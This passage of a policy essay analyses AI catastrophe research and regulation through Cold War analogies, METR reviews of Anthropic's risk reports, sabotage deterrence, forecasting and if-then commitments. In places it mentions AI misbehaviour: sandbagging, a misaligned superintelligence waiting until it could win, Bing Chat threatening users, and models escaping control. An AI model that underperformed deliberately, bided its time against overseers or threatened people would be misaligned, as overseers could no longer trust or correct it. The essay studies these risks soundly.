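It is harder to say whether the study of AI catastrophe does more good than harm, partly because of who does it. The Air Force paid for RAND, but RAND did not sell bombs. Anthropic sells the kind of system it warns about and is preparing to sell its shares to the public. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, as did Alexandr Wang, who founded a company that supplied training data to AI developers. According to the Breakthrough Journal essay, some people take AI builders' fears as proof that the danger is serious, while others suspect the builders want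 an excuse to cut enormous spending. A company also has a commercial reason to say that its own product is safe. These motives conflict, which makes it more important for outsiders to see the evidence.

### Old criticisms and new targets

Kahn's angriest critics thought he made a catastrophe sound bearable. People who write about AI catastrophe usually hear the opposite complaint, that they make an ordinary technology sound apocalyptic. The charge of callousness mostly doesn't apply to them, because someone who studies how an AI system might escape control is not planning to kill anybody. The charge applies again when analysts propose military strikes to stop a rival's AI project.

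Cohn's criticism of expert language applies in part. Anthropic's report, for example, discusses "diffuse sandbagging", where sandbagging means deliberately underperforming. But the report also considers whether such behavior could lead to catastrophic harm, so it takes the victims into account, unlike a count of surviving missiles. Cohn's other complaint, that experts ignore people who don't speak their language, is at least as relevant to a 186-page report that few outsiders will finish.

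With AI, the secrecy comes from companies rather than the military. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company's many redactions in METR's November study of its research made the work harder to check, but he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Kahn faced a similar choice over weapons data. But an elected government could overrule its own generals, while the public can't overrule a company unless legislators give it that authority.

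Green's attack on spurious numbers transfers almost unchanged, and has become the main argument against using estimates of AI risk in policy.

### Nuclear winter or nuclear war

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, argues that this comparison is out of date because it likens AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack and leaves out what scientists later learned about slower effects. The article prefers nuclear winter as an analogy, because AI might do its damage by disrupting one global system after another. It points to harms already spreading, such as disinformation and political polarization.

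The two analogies suggest different precautions. A government that fears a single decisive event will try to prevent it, while one that fears a cascade will also want to know which systems depend on which and to have reserves for when some fail.

But choosing between the analogies cannot settle how AI will behave. A misaligned superintelligence that waited until it could win would resemble a surprise attack much more than a change in the climate. The gradual version is not necessarily milder, either. If the severe estimates of nuclear winter are right, people would starve in countries that no bomb had hit. The article's most useful warning, which concerns policy, is that equating AI with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

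### Deterrence by sabotage

That warning applies to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a later paper co-written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement. The paper uses Kahn's phrase "thinking about the unthinkable" and models its main proposal on mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other would retaliate.

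Hendrycks and colleagues call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals have two reasons to stop it. The country might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the system against them. The rivals therefore threaten sabotage, ranging from covert interference with training to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical strikes on data centers. These threats should deter any country from making such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading AI powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend clear ladders of escalation, data centers far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what is going on inside.

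The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails on timing. A country can wait until it has been attacked before carrying out a threat of nuclear retaliation, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, based on an estimate of how close it is. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Spies report a bid 80 percent of the time when there is one and 10 percent of the time when there isn't. Over 1,000 such years, they would correctly report 40 bids and falsely report 95. A government that attacked after every report would be wrong about 70 percent of the time.

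Real spies might do better, but the line they would have to watch is unclear. Schelling thought the first use of a nuclear weapon was an obvious line because nobody could mistake it. AI projects become dangerous gradually, and even experts with extensive access have trouble saying how far one has gone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data, which is more than a foreign intelligence service would usually have. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but could say only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

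Attempts to protect AI projects would also make deterrence less stable. Missile submarines had the opposite effect on nuclear deterrence because an enemy could not destroy them, but deterrence by sabotage works only while the projects remain vulnerable. A country that feared sabotage would want to bury or hide its data centers, which would give its rivals more reason to suspect it and less time to act.

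The historical record on preventive strikes is mixed. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet program. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A strike on a data center in the United States or China could start the nuclear war that the strategists worked to prevent.

In the paper's favor, a cyberattack can ruin a training run without killing anyone, so governments would have many steps available short of war. Transparency into data centers would also be useful whether or not deterrence works. But the paper's appeal to Kahn supports only thinking about sabotage, not carrying it out.

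### Whether probabilities can justify restrictions

Studying an unlikely danger mostly takes money and time. But a government that acts on the research may take away people's freedom or income, so it owes them a better reason than the need to think ahead.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) base their argument on this difference in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept forecasts of human extinction as an academic exercise but object to governments relying on them, because a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give the example of restrictions on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies and researchers who lose access to such models can fairly ask where the estimate of the danger came from.

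A forecaster can defend a risk estimate by citing past cases. Insurers do this with car accidents, where the estimate might vary by perhaps 20 percent depending on which past accidents they use. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as precedents. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, neither shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.

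A forecaster can also base a probability on a theory. No asteroid has ever caused human extinction, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a huge one should arrive. That estimate is sound because large and small impacts obey the same physics. Nobody has established a comparable relation between today's AI failures and a total loss of control.

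That leaves personal judgment, and the judgments differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor call such figures "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A good record on other questions can't show whose feelings to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never reports a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, the two would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster had a 95 percent chance of scoring higher. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

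This goes too far, because the number is so large only when most of the questions concern fairly ordinary events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1 percent were right, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Questions about rare events can therefore reveal a habit of overestimating small probabilities fairly quickly. But they show how a forecaster judges floods or coups, and skill at those may not extend to superintelligence, so the lack of similar cases remains the main difficulty.

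Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help on balance even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They favor resilience, meaning the capacity to limit damage and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. Their expectation of slow change is also a forecast about a technology with no exact precedent, so it deserves the same scrutiny as the alarming forecasts. Slow adoption also offers less protection if a company uses the first dangerous system internally, before the rest of society has adopted anything.

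Their rule of accepting only policies that would be worthwhile even without any danger also has a drawback. Taken literally, it would forbid most insurance, since a premium is wasted money if the risk is negligible. A government that followed the rule would in effect be planning as if there were no danger.

A reader who commented on the essay similarly asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Their best answer is that people who want to restrict others bear the burden of proof. That is a principle about fairness, and it can be right even if the restrictions would reduce the danger. Better forecasts would not settle how much weight the principle should carry when everyone is at risk, because that is a moral question.

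Another commenter pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the probability of catastrophe, and that even a reliable estimate of the probability itself doesn't provide this. A law that reduces a 10 percent risk to 9.99 percent does less good than one that reduces a 1 percent risk to 0.5 percent.

### Regulation that produces evidence

Requiring evidence before regulating AI can also keep that evidence from appearing. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that what people know about AI risk depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal and what researchers find easy to measure. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, but Microsoft never published an account of what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid putting dangers in writing. One guide for corporate lawyers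 warns that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help the other side in court.

A good safety record can also mislead people. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and that the earlier successes led engineers to neglect warnings. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about 39 percent of the time.

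Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies, which for decades demanded more proof in order to delay regulation. They report that five of the seventeen people who signed one prominent call for evidence had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds. By 1965 smokers were dying in numbers that researchers could count, and the tobacco companies denied that evidence, whereas people who doubt AI catastrophe are pointing out a lack of evidence. The ozone layer is a closer parallel because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, though people remember that case because the prediction was right.

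The paper's most useful distinction is between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, since these produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

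The paper may underestimate the downside of registration. It calls the downside practically negligible, and for a company that spends billions on computing power it probably is. But a required report can become a formality. If a company would have written the same reassuring report whether or not its system was safe, the report has a likelihood ratio of one and is no evidence of safety. It could do harm if officials became less vigilant after reading it. To address this, the paper proposes opening the documents to regulators, the public and the courts, so that someone outside the company has a reason to look for mistakes.

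Much of this agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, who also want governments to gather evidence and respond to it. But Casper and colleagues see the evidence as preparation for possible restrictions, while Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rule out restrictions on development for now.

The same split underlies the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which acting early may entrench useless measures and waiting may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is hardest for measures that are expensive, permanent and uninformative. If an incident reporting rule turns out to be useless, the reports will help show that, and the rule can be repealed after a few years at little loss.

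### How METR judged a "low" risk

Anthropic's August report is a current example of experts assessing a catastrophic risk without a track record to draw on. It rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from the remaining kinds of misalignment. It supports these claims with experience from earlier models and from training processes designed to produce misaligned ones.

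Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

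The reason for the rating matters more to policy than the rating itself. Unlike the layered safety argument for the collider in Geneva, Anthropic's case depends mostly on one layer if METR is right, and that layer weakens as models become more capable. A government that read only the word "low" would not know that it can't rely on the rating indefinitely.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The absence of a catastrophe hardly tests these judgments, so they are not yet a useful track record.

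Smaller claims in the reports are easier to test, and at least one safeguard has failed. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the automated filters that should block dangerous requests about chemistry and biology. This is a reason to expect that other safeguards have faults the company hasn't found, though it does not show that the company's models are misaligned.

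The October review also had limits. METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they made minor changes after its comments but did not change any conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's report also includes a review by Claude, which is a questionable choice of reviewer because the question is whether Claude models can be trusted.

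### Monitoring, conditional promises and a halt

METR's findings do not justify an immediate halt, since its best guess is that current risk is low. They do justify closer monitoring, because METR doubts that existing methods would reveal a higher risk. Possible measures differ in what they cost, how easily people can undo them and what they reveal:

| Measure | Cost if the danger is small | How easily people can undo it | What it reveals |
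|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and outside review | Staff time, paperwork, some exposure of trade secrets | Easily, though nobody can take back a leaked secret | A good deal, if reviewers get real access |
| If-then commitments | Little until a model reaches the threshold | Easily, and perhaps too easily if they are voluntary | Whether models have reached particular abilities |
| A halt by one company | Lost revenue and perhaps a lost lead | The company can resume, but may not catch up | Little about stronger models, but more about existing ones |
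| A halt by every developer | Delayed benefits for everyone, and the cost of enforcement | Governments can lift it, but cannot recover the lost time | Much the same, with more time for study |

In an if-then commitment, a developer states in advance what it will do if its models acquire a specific ability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will not release it until certain safeguards work. A statement carried by the Australian news agency AAP about the 2026 international report lists such commitments among the practical ways to reduce serious failures.

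People can agree on such a promise without agreeing on how likely the danger is. Suppose the safeguards would cost $1 billion. A skeptic who sees a 2 percent chance of the model acquiring the ability can accept the promise because they expect to pay only $20 million on average. Someone who sees a 60 percent chance expects to pay $600 million, but can accept that because they think the safeguards are much more likely to be needed. The promise also states its condition explicitly, which addresses Nordmann's complaint that speculative writers tend to drop the "if".

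But the promise depends on the threshold, and METR could not say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed one. Anthropic's August report also lists changes to two thresholds, one for automated research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may change a threshold because it has learned something, or because its models are about to cross the old one. Outsiders can more easily tell which reason applies if the company has to announce and defend the change well before its models get close.

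A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. When Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with a third version in 2026, it dropped commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a rigid rule written in 2023 might require a useless safeguard today. But if a company can revise a rule when following it becomes expensive, other companies and governments cannot rely on that rule. A law could allow revisions but have someone other than the company decide on them.

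A general halt is the most drastic option, and whether it is justified depends on whether it would make the world safer, which estimates of the total danger can't settle. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people alive would kill about 13,000 times as many, so a halt would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.0075 percentage points. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI is 50 times that size. But if the halt raised the chance by 0.0075 points, perhaps by handing the lead to a developer who ignored it, it would lead to 1.2 million more deaths on average.

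A halt is easier to defend when it is tied to a particular task. Amodei says that Anthropic had a new class of models, Mythos, in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, it offered them to selected partners for cyberdefense. Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting, but companies used the time to secure their systems. Anthropic delayed the models' release, not their development, and a delay of this kind would not protect anyone from a model that was dangerous inside the company.

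Governments that are unsure whether a general halt would help can still prepare for one. They can require developers to report how much computing power they have and where it is, and to document how they would shut down their systems. Both measures are on Casper and colleagues' list, and both would be inexpensive precautions, like McNamara's spare missile factory.
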